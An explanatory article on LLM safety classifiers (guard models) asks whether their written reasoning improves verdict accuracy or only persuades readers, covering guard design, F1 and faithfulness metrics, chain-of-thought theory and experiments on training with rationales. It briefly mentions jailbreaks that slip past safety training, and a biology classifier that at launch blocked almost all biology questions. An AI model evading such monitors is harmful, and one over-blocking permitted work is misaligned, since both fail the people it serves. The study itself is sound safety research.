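# Does Written Reasoning Make Language-Model Safety Classifiers More Accurate, or Only More Convincing?

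## What is a safety classifier, and when does its reasoning count as helping?

A safety classifier, or guard model, reads what a person sends to an AI system, what the system answers, or both, and labels the text as harmful or harmless, or as breaking or following a written policy. It usually runs as a separate model beside the chatbot it protects. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which introduces one such guard, describes guards as a common safety layer, used so that developers don't have to rely only on what the chatbot learned about safe behavior in training. Older guards give little more than a label. Many newer ones write out reasons before giving a label, and developers tend to say that these reasons both make the label more accurate and let people see why the model chose it. Reasons can have one of these effects without the other. For example, a reader may find them sound even though the model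 would have given the same label without them.

### Inputs, labels and place in a product

*Llama Guard* (2023), by Inan, Upasani and colleagues at Meta, describes a design that many later guards follow. The model receives a numbered list of harm categories with notes on what each allows and forbids, an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's, the conversation, and the required output format. It then writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, for unsafe text, a second line with the codes of the violated categories. The verdict is the first token (the word or part of a word that a language model produces at each step), so an operator can use the probability the model assigns to "unsafe" at that position as a score and flag whatever exceeds a chosen threshold. Because the category list is part of the input, a company can supply its own rules at run time, called a custom policy,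 without retraining the model.

Researchers now commonly test guards on three labels: whether the user's prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. Refusal needs its own label because it does not follow from the other two. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, which is a running program. A correct answer and a needless refusal are both harmless, so a harm label cannot distinguish a helpful chatbot from an overcautious one.

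The simplest deployment puts the guard between the chatbot and the user. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) gives a formula for this setup, in which the user sees the chatbot's answer if the guard labels it safe and a fixed refusal if not. This requires running a second model for every answer. Rao and colleagues found that adding their guard cut the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a model past its safety training, from 79.8% to 2.4%.

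Commercial products can do more than show an answer or refuse. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a classifier that sends the requests it flags to a less capable model. At launch, the classifier blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic then rewrote the rules behind it and retrained it, which cut the number of requests sent to the less capable model by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic runs such checks on every user request to Fable 5 and its successors 5.1 and 5.2, so even a small error rate affects many people. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes small, fast classifiers that pick out content in sensitive areas such as biology and self-harm, which a slower reasoning model then reviews. OpenAI says it doesn't use the reasoning model on everything because of the time and compute it requires.

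### One prompt, two kinds of guard

Take an invented prompt: "Where should I stand to shoot a wedding without the guests noticing me?" The writer is a photographer.

A label-only guard reads this prompt and outputs "safe". It may still assign "unsafe" a probability of 0.3, because the word "shoot" appears near mentions of a crowd and of going unnoticed. The prompt passes if the operator sets the threshold for flagging at 0.5, but is blocked if the threshold is 0.2.

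A reasoning guard first writes out some reasoning, such as "To shoot a wedding normally means to photograph it. Staying out of the guests' way is part of the job. The prompt mentions no weapon and no intent to hurt anyone." Then it outputs "safe". The reasoning is part of the model's input when it generates that verdict, so it could in principle influence the verdict.

The reasoning guard's output is more informative to a reader, but the verdict is the same. We can just as easily imagine the guard writing, in equally good prose, that the user "seeks a concealed position near a crowd" and concluding "unsafe". To find out which happens more often, we need to count verdicts over many prompts, with and without the reasoning.

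Developers currently build both kinds, sometimes on the same language models. *TRACE* (2026) lists two guard families that Alibaba built on its Qwen3 models: Qwen3Guard, which was trained on 1.19 million prompts and responses with safety labels, and YuFeng-XGuard, which centers on reasoning.

### How a guard learns to write reasons

Developers typically make a guard by fine-tuning a general-purpose language model with supervision. They show the model inputs paired with the outputs they want and adjust its weights to make those outputs more probable. For a label-only guard, the wanted output is the label. Inan and colleagues had in-house specialists label 13,997 prompts and responses, and trained their guard on three quarters of them.

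A reasoning guard should output a rationale followed by a label, but existing datasets mostly contained only labels. In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) generated the missing rationales with a teacher model, a model whose outputs another model learns to imitate. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o each item with its correct labels and asked for the reasoning steps in between, so the teacher was justifying answers it had already been given. This produced about 127,000 examples containing some 460,000 reasoning steps.

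Write X for the item and the instruction, R for the rationale and Y for the labels. Fine-tuning on these examples minimizes

−log P(R, Y | X) = −log P(R | X) − log P(Y | X, R).

A reasoning guard learns to write a rationale from the item X, and to predict the labels Y from the item and the rationale together. A label-only guard trained on the same items minimizes only −log P(Y | X). Because a rationale has far more tokens than a label, most of the text a reasoning guard learns to produce is rationale.

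### Counting a guard's mistakes

Suppose a guard judges 1,000 prompts, of which 70 are harmful.

| | Guard flags it | Guard passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Harmless | 24 | 906 | 930 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful, here 56/80, or 70%. Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the guard flags, 56/70, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags anyway, 24/930, or 2.6%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

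F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.70 × 0.80 / 1.50 ≈ 74.7%.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 96.2%, but a guard that passed everything would score 93%. Harmful content can be even rarer in real traffic. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, found that only 3.4% of randomly sampled OpenAI production data deserved any harm label, so a guard that passed all of it would be right more than 96% of the time.

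F1 avoids this problem because it ignores the prompts a classifier correctly passes and because, as the harmonic mean of precision and recall, it is low when either one is low. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI's moderation service of the time had a precision of 84.3% but a recall of only 11.7%, for an F1 of 20.6%. HateBERT, an older hate-speech model, had low precision instead, at 6.3%, with a recall of 77.3% and an F1 of 11.6%.

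One weakness of F1 is that it depends on the proportion of harmful items in the test set. If 57% of the items were harmful and the guard in the table kept the same recall and false-positive rate, its precision would rise to about 98% and its F1 to about 88%. F1 also describes only a single threshold. An operator who can tolerate very few false alarms may care more about recall at a fixed false-positive rate, such as the share of harmful items the guard catches when its threshold lets it flag only 1% of harmless ones.

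### The test sets

The same few public test sets recur in this literature. ToxicChat has 10,166 prompts that real users typed into a demonstration of the chatbot Vicuna in 2023, about 7% of them toxic. The OpenAI Moderation set, from Markov and colleagues, has 1,680 texts labeled under OpenAI's harm categories. WildGuardTest, from Rao and colleagues, began as 1,725 synthetic prompt-response pairs, some direct and some in jailbreak form, each judged by three annotators. BeaverTails, by Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), is a large collection of question-answer pairs, more than half of them unsafe. Annotators judged each pair as a whole across 14 harm categories. XSTest, by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), has 250 safe prompts that look unsafe and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. Rao and colleagues added a set of responses to it to test how well guards detect harmful answers and refusals.

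The labels in these sets are human judgments, and people disagree. On BeaverTails, annotators agreed about the safety label roughly 82% of the time. On WildGuardTest, Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.72 for refusal but only 0.55 for prompt harm and 0.50 for answer harm. With labels like these, a one-point gap between two guards is weak evidence that one is more accurate.

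Researchers usually summarize the results as an average. For each of the three tasks, Liu and colleagues average the F1 scores across test sets, weighted by test set size. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, does the same and then reports the unweighted mean of the three task scores as the headline figure.

### Plausible, faithful, useful

F1 measures the accuracy of a classifier's verdicts, so describing its reasons requires other terms. The usual starting point is *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which defines plausibility as "how convincing the interpretation is to humans" and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process.

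Plausibility is fairly easy to measure. *UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to do so: compare the rationale with one a person wrote or marked, or ask people whether it makes sense as a reason for the verdict.

Faithfulness is harder to measure, and human ratings don't capture it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people need the explanation because they don't already understand how the model decided, so their ratings can only measure plausibility. Comparing the rationale with a correct human answer also fails, since a faithful account of a wrong verdict has to reflect whatever went wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies what it explains and a determined critic will always find a counterexample.

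Researchers can test a rationale by intervening. For rationales that consist of highlighted words, Chan and colleagues use two measures. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's confidence in its verdict after deleting the highlighted words, and sufficiency is the drop after deleting everything else. Suppose a guard flags the wedding prompt as unsafe with a confidence of 0.7 and highlights "shoot". If deleting that word lowers its confidence in "unsafe" to 0.1, comprehensiveness is 0.6 and the word mattered to the verdict. Free-form reasoning is not a selection of input words, so researchers have to test it by changing the reasoning itself and checking whether the verdict changes.

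Some guard developers want faithfulness for its own sake. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) argues that no existing guard offers an explanation that is both faithful and actionable.

Usefulness here means how much the rationale changes the quality of the guard's verdicts, compared with the same system without it. It does not include the performance of a person who reads the explanation, which Jacovi and Goldberg discuss separately. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and would make better decisions, but the highlights would not show how the model decided or improve its answers.

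"Without it" is ambiguous, because rationales can enter a guard in training, at run time or both. That allows four versions of one system, with the same base model and the same labeled items. Let each letter stand for the quality of that version's verdicts, for instance its F1:

| | Writes reasoning before the verdict | Gives the verdict directly |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on rationales and labels | A | B |
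| Trained on labels only | C | D |

A − B is the usefulness of writing reasoning at run time, for a guard that has already learned from rationales. A − C is the usefulness of rationales in training, for a guard that will write reasoning anyway. A − D removes reasoning from both places, and this is what usefulness means when nothing more is specified. It is the comparison Na makes. The differences are connected:

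A − D = (A − B) + (B − D).

If B − D accounts for the whole gain, a reasoning guard could therefore be more accurate than its label-only counterpart even though the text it writes at run time contributes nothing. Any of these differences can also be negative. Each is a net figure, so reasoning that corrects 30 verdicts and spoils 30 others leaves accuracy unchanged.

### How the three come apart

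A rationale can be plausible without being useful to the classifier. Some methods extract rationales only after the classifier has finished training. Chan and colleagues note that these rationales cannot affect the classifier's performance. Their usefulness is therefore zero, even if raters find all of them convincing. The same is true of explanations that a guard writes after its verdict, provided it was never trained on such explanations.

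Reasoning can also be useful but implausible. A guard might write "shoot=photo, no weapon, ok" before its verdict and catch more harmful prompts, with no more false alarms, than an otherwise identical guard that outputs only a label. Raters who want an argument would mark these notes down, even though they help the guard classify. This example is hypothetical, but there is some reason to expect convincing explanations and good classification to diverge. Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, treat them as two separate training goals, and pushing their classifiers toward more plausible explanations sometimes slightly reduced performance.

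An explanation can faithfully report why a classifier reached a verdict even when the verdict is wrong. Markov and colleagues found that their moderation model gave high hate scores to texts containing the "#" sign, probably because many of the hateful examples in its training data were short tweets. If the model had explained one of these verdicts with "this text contains a #", the explanation would have been faithful, but the reason would have been terrible and the verdict could easily have been wrong. Such an explanation would show a developer what to repair, but it wouldn't help a user whose harmless post the model had flagged.

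### Two good scores side by side

Developers often report that a reasoning guard is accurate and that people approve of its reasons. Neither figure shows whether the reasoning improved the verdicts, because both describe a single system. Measuring the improvement requires comparing the guard's accuracy with and without reasoning.

A guard can be accurate and write reasons that raters approve of even when the reasoning doesn't improve its accuracy. Suppose the guard in the table of counts, which got 962 of 1,000 verdicts right, writes reasons. Raters approve of the reasons for 97% of its right verdicts and half of its 38 wrong ones, about 95% overall, so they approve more often when the verdict is right. If the same base model, trained on the labels alone, gets the same 962 right, the usefulness of the reasoning is zero.

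This pattern can arise even if the written reasoning doesn't improve the verdicts. A more capable base model writes better prose and also gives better verdicts, without either causing the other. A correct verdict can also raise the reasoning's rating, because it is easier to argue convincingly for a right answer than for a wrong one.

Comparing a reasoning guard with somebody else's label-only guard does not isolate the effect of reasoning. Liu and colleagues report that their 8-billion-parameter reasoning guard beats Llama Guard 3, a model of the same size, by an average of 20.84 points of F1. But the two guards also learned from different data, and Liu and colleagues added a second training stage that concentrates on hard items. Na objects that reported gains of this kind mix the effect of reasoning with those of architecture, scale, data and training objective. Na instead uses a same-base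 comparison, training one base model twice on the same 127,465 examples with the same schedule, once to write the reasoning and then the verdict, and once to write only the verdict.

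## How could text a model writes for itself improve its verdict?

A reasoning guard bases its written reasons on the prompt it is judging. It gets no new information as it writes, so it isn't obvious how the text could improve the verdict.

### No new information

Let X be the prompt, R the reasoning text and Y the true label. The guard produces R from X, its fixed weights and some random sampling, and neither the weights nor the random draws depend on the label of this particular prompt. Someone who already knows X therefore learns nothing more about Y by reading R. In the notation of information theory,

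I(Y; R | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, R) = 0.

Here H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about the label that remains for someone who knows X, and I(Y; R | X), the conditional mutual information, is the part of that uncertainty that R removes. Na uses this argument against reasoning guards but concedes that it is "almost definitional" and concerns information rather than computation. The argument also applies only at run time. GPT-4o wrote the rationales in Liu and colleagues' training data after seeing the correct labels, so those rationales can contain hints about the label that the prompt lacks.

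The formula assumes a reader who can work out everything that X implies, however long that takes. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an intercepted message in code. In principle the coded text contains everything the plain text does, since unlimited computation would break the code. In practice only the plain text is of any use to a reader. Xu and colleagues therefore measure uncertainty for a limited set of predictors V:

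H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log f[X](Y) that any predictor f in V can reach.

For a guard, V could be the set of verdicts it can compute in a single pass. H_V(Y | X) − H_V(Y | X, R) can then be positive even though I(Y; R | X) is zero, because R may contain something that the guard would miss in a single pass over X. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, make a similar point about AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play without learning from human games. The rules of its games and its learning algorithm are both short to describe, yet the program still seems to have learned something.

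In Xu and colleagues' framework, extra text can never hurt, because a predictor can always ignore it. A real guard has one set of weights and gives its verdict with the text in its input, whether the text is good or bad, so the difference the text makes can also be negative.

### What a written step adds

Most language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. A layer can use only what the layers below it have computed, so the depth of the stack limits how many steps the model can take in a row when each depends on the last. Writing a token gets around this limit because the model feeds the token back in and runs the whole stack again. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that T written steps raise the number of possible serial steps from the depth of the network to T. They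 also trained transformers on tasks that seem to require working in sequence, such as repeated squaring. A shallow model could do these tasks if it wrote out the steps, while models that didn't needed great depth or failed.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, describe each written token as a kind of recurrent state, a stored result that the model can return to later. They found that a model can track any process that moves between finitely many states if the number of tokens it writes grows in proportion to the length of the input. If that number grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the model gains little, and they could not identify a concrete problem on which so few tokens would help.

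These theorems describe what happens as inputs get longer, but a moderation policy with three clauses is short, and combining a handful of conditions with "and", "or" and "not" takes only a few layers. *Test, then Route* (2026) examined how models carry out a single if-then rule from their prompt, including one with "block" and "allow" as the possible answers. In Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, the paper could separate the model's judgment of whether the condition held from its choice of answer word, even though the model had written no reasoning.

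Large models can do much more than this without writing anything. Ward, Gould and Woodruff's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 correctly answers about half of the questions that take people roughly three minutes. For the newer GPT-6 Astra, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the question length for the same success rate is probably 15 to 40 minutes.

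Guards tend to be far smaller, and the main obstacle for them may be learning to reason without writing out the steps. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained small models from scratch on questions that require chaining two, three or four facts. The models learned to answer in one pass, but the training data they needed grew exponentially with the number of facts, and the number of layers they needed grew linearly. So a small guard might do better by writing out its steps, even on questions it could in principle answer in one pass.

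### A ban, an exception and an exception to the exception

Suppose a home-repair site gives its guard this invented policy:

- **Ban:** Do not explain how to open a lock without its key.
- **Own-home exception:** The ban does not apply if the user is locked out of their own home.
- **Court-order limit:** The own-home exception does not apply if a court has told the user to stay away.

A user writes: "Locked out of my own house! My wife changed the locks after the judge told me to stay away. Which pick do I need for a five-pin cylinder?"

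Let B stand for "asks how to open a lock without its key", E for "it is the user's own home" and C for "a court has told the user to stay away". The message breaks the policy if

B and not (E and not C).

A guard that works in steps might first write that the user wants to pick a lock, so the ban applies and the provisional verdict is "unsafe". It might then write that the house is his own, so the own-home exception changes the verdict to "safe". Finally, it might write that a judge has told him to stay away, which cancels the exception and changes the verdict back to "unsafe". When the guard considers the judge's order, it doesn't have to work out again whose house it is, because it has already written that down.

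A guard that reacted only to the word "pick" would also output "unsafe", so a correct label here doesn't show that the guard applied the policy. If the user had lost his key, the correct verdict would be "safe", and the guard that reacted only to "pick" would get it wrong. A test needs both versions of the message to distinguish that guard from one that applies the policy.

A policy that bans abuse without exceptions prohibits the message "You're vermin and I hope somebody breaks your legs". The message contains an insult and a wish for violence, and no later clause can reverse the verdict. The guard could write a paragraph about it, but would have no intermediate result to store there.

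Current models have trouble with nested exceptions. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that frontier models got all 43 scenarios right when the rules were ordinary eligibility conditions, but failed systematically once exceptions were nested two or more levels deep. In *RuleWeaver* (2026), models given 200 complex rules at a time applied exception rules correctly only 34.6% of the time, the lowest rate for any type of rule. The *RuleWeaver* models made these errors even though they wrote out their analysis and cited the rules they relied on.

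### Other ways the text can help or hurt

Text can also help by putting the relevant policy clause next to the facts it applies to. A long policy may mention court orders pages before the user's message, and the guard can copy that clause into its reasoning. *AdaGuard* (2026) includes a scoring guide that rewards this in guards' reasoning. Reasoning that could describe any safety policy gets the lowest score for specificity, and the top score requires an analysis that would have been substantively different under a different policy.

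Writing may also help by letting the guard collect evidence before it gives its verdict. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for guards with written policies, found that models often rely on one phrase that resembles an exception and miss the context that rules the exception out. In the lock message, that phrase would be "my own house". A guard that first lists every relevant fact, including the judge's order, is more likely to detect that the exception doesn't apply.

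But a guard can make the same mistake in writing, which makes matters worse because the text becomes part of the input to its verdict. It might write "the user owns the house, so the request is fine", for example, and then rely on that sentence. Suppose a verdict takes three steps, the guard gets each one right 95% of the time independently, and any error makes the verdict wrong. The guard will then be right 0.95³ of the time, or about 86%, which is worse than a label-only guard that is right 90% of the time. At 98% per step, the reasoning guard would be right about 94% of the time and would be the more accurate of the two. This calculation is simplified, since a later step can catch an earlier error and two errors can cancel out.

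The guard may also fill in a template. After training on many thousands of similar rationales, it could learn to write "The user asks about X, which could facilitate harm" for almost anything. Such text still gives the model extra passes through its layers, but it stores nothing about the case. *Why2Speak* (2026), which tested models that had to decide whether to intervene, offers some evidence that content matters beyond the extra passes. When a model kept the first half of its own reasoning, its decisions were modestly closer to those it made with the full reasoning than when neutral filler of matching length replaced it.

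### Which tasks have gained from written reasoning

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, September 2024) is the best-known study of where chain of thought helps. It collected 1,218 comparisons between reasoning and direct answers from 110 papers and added new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. In the published comparisons, reasoning added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average score was 56.8 with reasoning and 56.1 without. On MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, as much as 95% of the gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's output.

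Sprague and colleagues then separated planning from execution. They had models turn a problem into a program or a set of logical formulas, then compared answering directly from that plan with working through it step by step. Most of the gain came from working through the plan, and giving it to an external solver usually did even better. The lock policy could partly be handled this way. A few lines of code could evaluate "B and not (E and not C)" without error, but someone would still have to read the message to decide whether E and C are true.

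Some of the exceptions in their data are close to policy work. Reasoning helped on a legal-argument task and on MuSR, whose murder mysteries require working out whether a suspect had motive, means and opportunity. Dividing tasks into mathematics and everything else is therefore too crude to predict whether reasoning will help guard models. The number of steps that depend on each other looks like a better predictor.

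Sprague and colleagues tested 2024 models that were prompted to reason. Developers have since trained models specifically to reason at length, so the finding needed checking again. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) compared such models with ordinary counterparts on puzzles of adjustable difficulty. The ordinary models did as well or better on easy puzzles, while the reasoning models did better on medium ones. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested how well models understand what other people believe and intend. Reasoning models scored higher on one benchmark, but on another they scored lower than their counterparts in every pairing.

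The closest later check on guards' kind of work is by Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *TextReasoningBench*, who tested text classification directly. On large models, simple chain of thought typically added 1 to 3%. Small models varied wildly, as these scores show (macro-F1, which averages the F1 of each class):

| Model and task | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, irony | 70.2 | 62.0 |
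| Llama-3.1-8B, sarcasm | 62.1 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, irony | 44.0 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, sarcasm | 32.0 | 53.0 |

Guo and colleagues take gains like Qwen's as a sign that reasoning helps with implied meaning. That may be right, but Qwen's direct answers on sarcasm were correct only 32% of the time in a two-way choice, which is worse than chance, so reasoning may only have corrected a strong bias toward one label. None of the five datasets concerns safety, and these models, unlike guard models, were not trained for their task.

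### Are harm labels too simple to need reasoning?

Na argues that moderation is one of the tasks that gain nothing from written reasoning. The same-base comparison found no gain in accuracy, and Na also offers a reason to expect none. Na trained a 395-million-parameter encoder, which reads the whole input at once and outputs a label without generating text, then projected its internal representations onto a single line. Position on that line separated harmful from harmless items with an AUC of 0.926, meaning that a randomly chosen harmful item scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 92.6% of the time. Na concludes that the decision is nearly linearly separable, so it has "no serial structure for a chain to exploit".

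The measurement doesn't support that conclusion, because Na took it after the encoder had processed the input. The encoder ends in linear classifiers, and training adjusts everything before them to make the labels easy for them to separate. If the training succeeds, the final representation will be close to linearly separable, however complicated the original task was. Xu and colleagues treat this as normal in deep learning, where good feature extraction lets a very simple classifier predict well.

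The lock policy makes this concrete. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. Then

violation = B − B×E + B×E×C.

The verdict is linear in B, B×E and B×E×C, but not in the three facts B, E and C alone. A network that has computed those products internally will show a clean linear separation at its last layer, and computing them means applying the ban, the exception and the exception to the exception. We therefore can't tell from a high AUC at that layer how much computation came before it.

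A second measurement has the same problem. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) fitted a one-dimensional classifier to the representations of a reasoning guard that handles both text and images, and got an AUC of 90.9% on text and 75.0% on images. Na read these representations at the verdict, after the guard had written its reasoning, so they can't show how hard the decision was before the guard wrote anything.

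The encoder's F1 shows that one pass can reach a given accuracy on the usual test sets, and the AUC adds little to this. An average over those sets could also hide a minority of prompts that need several steps. Na expects reasoning to help on some of these, naming multi-step policies, compositional rules and, in the later paper, prompts whose intent is ambiguous.

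## Do rationales that people find convincing make better classifiers?

One experiment tested whether models become more accurate when trained on rationales that people rate highly, which would let developers use ratings to choose training data. The models trained on the lowest-rated reasoning were usually the most accurate, but the experiment used questions about dates, not harmful content.

### Four kinds of reasoning

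In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati used CoTemp QA, a set of questions about which facts about a person were true at the same time. A typical question lists ten jobs with their dates and asks where else the person worked while employed at a certain university. They fine-tuned four models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on up to 3,798 of these questions and tested them on another 950. They trained each model four times, each time on a different kind of reasoning text, or trace, followed by the correct answer.

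The longest traces came from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. Bhambri and colleagues kept only those that ended in the right answer. They had GPT-4o-mini condense each one into a short summary and, separately, write an explanation of how R1 had reached its answer. The fourth kind, verified traces, came from a program that filled in a template with the type of time relation and the facts that determine the answer.

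To find out what people thought of these texts, Bhambri and colleagues recruited 25 raters for each kind through Prolific, an online platform for study participants. Each rater saw five questions with the model's answer and one kind of reasoning, and scored statements about the reasoning from 1 to 5. These are some of the results:

| | R1 traces | Summaries | Explanations | Verified traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
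| I could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| It helped me understand why the model concluded what it did | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| It is consistent with the facts provided | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

The paper calls these figures medians, but the median of whole-number ratings is always a whole or half number, so they are presumably means.

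The R1 traces scored lowest on every statement about the reasoning, at about 3.3 to 3.5, and the verified traces scored highest, at about 4.6 to 4.9. But training on R1 traces gave the highest accuracy in three of the four models, all except Qwen3-8B. Training on verified traces gave lower accuracy than training on R1 traces, summaries or explanations in all four.

Length may explain both results. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), a companion paper, prints some of the traces that raters saw. In one, about the French politician Gilbert Collard, R1 goes through his posts one by one, discusses whether party membership counts as a "position", and sets aside two entries as likely data errors. The verified trace for the same question is two sentences long. A longer trace takes longer to read, but it also gives the model more text to learn from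 and more tokens to compute with before it answers. The experiment therefore shows that ratings were a poor guide to which of these texts to train on, but not that being hard to read makes reasoning more useful.

How far this extends to guard models is uncertain. The raters were laypeople who judged five questions each. Anyone can check whether two date ranges overlap, but judging a moderation rationale may require knowing the policy. The comparison between ratings and accuracy also rests on only four data points, one for each kind of text. Other kinds, such as reasoning that is both long and well organized, could easily break the pattern.

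### Wrong reasoning with the right answer

People tend to reject a rationale if they notice it is false. In the companion paper, Bhambri and colleagues tested whether false reasoning is also worse to train on. For each question, they had a program choose the wrong question type and the wrong facts, then attached the correct answer. They compared models trained on these traces with models trained on verified traces or on answers alone.

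One test question asks where a man worked while he was at Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. After training on false traces, Llama-3.2-1B wrote that the relevant fact was a job he held in February 1959, but then gave the right answer, a museum that employed him from 1964 to 1975.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on CoTemp QA and two other reading tests. MARCO uses real search queries with long web passages, and bAbI uses simple reasoning puzzles.

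| Test and model | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

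Incorrect traces beat correct ones in three of the seven rows, by 11 points in the first. Correct traces won the other four, including the one with the largest model, so false reasoning is not generally better. But if reasoning helped because it was true, correct traces should have won in nearly every row.

The comparison with answers alone is more relevant to guards. Correct traces beat answers alone in only two rows, one of them by just 0.3 points. The other gain, on MARCO with Qwen3-1.7B, is large, but the answers-only figure of 3.4% is so far below the smaller Llama model's that something other than the lack of reasoning may have lowered it.

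Bhambri and colleagues suspect that the models learned the format of the traces rather than their content. If they are right, a rater who checks whether a trace is true is checking something that had little effect on the model's answer.

### Harmful combinations of images and captions

*Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (Saha, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest test on harmful content. It introduces MuPHI, a benchmark of 1,630 images with overlaid text, 659 of them harmful. In the harmful items, neither the image nor the text is harmful by itself. For example, a picture of someone eating with chopsticks is harmless with the caption "lunch break", but the caption "strange food tastes" makes it a slight against East Asian people. The harmful items cover hate speech, physical harm, pornography and fraud.

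Models that were given the correct label wrote a rationale for every item, much as GPT-4o did for Liu and colleagues' guard. Three vision-language models received each image with its label and an instruction to argue for that label. The pipeline discarded any rationale that ended in a different verdict, and a fourth model merged the rest into one.

A model gave these rationales scores above 9 out of 10. Two human annotators reviewed 330 of them, checking the target of the harm and the logic and editing the text where needed, but they gave no ratings, so the scores don't show whether people found the rationales convincing. Saha and colleagues report that the annotators' versions had similarity scores of 0.86 and 0.88 on two measures, but both annotators were editing the same draft, so their versions were bound to resemble each other.

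GPT-5.4-mini then compared the unedited rationales with the edited ones. Its scores averaged 9.14 for describing the same visual content and 9.34 for coherently connecting that content to the label. Because the annotators started from the unedited rationales, these scores partly reflect how little they changed. The scores suggest that the rationales needed few corrections, which is some evidence of plausibility, but nobody asked a group of readers whether the rationales were convincing.

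Saha and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, in two ways. One version learned to output only a label, and the other learned to write a rationale and then a verdict. They did this for MuPHI and for three sets of real memes. For the label-only version, the paper's text and its results table give different macro-F1 scores:

| Test set | Rationale and label | Label only (text) | Label only (table) |
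|---|---|---|---|
| MuPHI | 78.4 | 88.4 | 90.0 |
| Harm-C, COVID memes | 38.3 | 78.0 | 74.2 |
| Harm-P, political memes | 54.3 | 74.5 | 66.0 |
| Facebook Hateful Memes | 61.9 | – | 60.4 |

Whichever figures are right, the version that wrote rationales did worse on three of the four sets. The MuPHI gap of 10 to 12 points is imprecise because the test set has only 96 items. Ten points is about ten verdicts, and the standard error of the difference is roughly five points. Harm-C and Harm-P each have more than 350 test items and still show gaps of at least 11 points. On Hateful Memes, the version that wrote rationales scored 1.5 points higher, which is well within the noise for 500 items.

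The score of 38.3 on Harm-C is odd, since random guessing gets 50. A model that gives almost every meme the same label would score about that low, so training on rationales may have strongly biased this model toward one verdict, which is a different failure from misreading many individual memes.

This comparison removes rationales from both training and run time, so it can't show whether using them in training or at run time hurt performance. It also covers only one base model and one way of using rationales. Saha and colleagues got better results by training the model on labels first, then rewarding it for particular qualities of its reasoning.

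The paper includes an example of the rationale-trained model failing. The image shows two $100 bills coming out of a printer, with the text "look like a million bucks". The model correctly described the image and quoted the text, and even wrote that the image suggests the user can print out money. But it interpreted this as encouragement to seek financial success, called the message one of "financial empowerment", and labeled the item benign without making the connection to counterfeiting.

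The rationale is fluent and well organized, and only a small part of it is wrong. Saha and colleagues think this is the problem with fine-tuning on rationales. Training rewards the model for every token that matches the example, so the model can do well by learning to describe the image, quote the caption and write in the right tone. The step that decides the verdict may be a dozen words out of more than a hundred, and ordinary fine-tuning gives those words no extra weight.

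### What ratings measure

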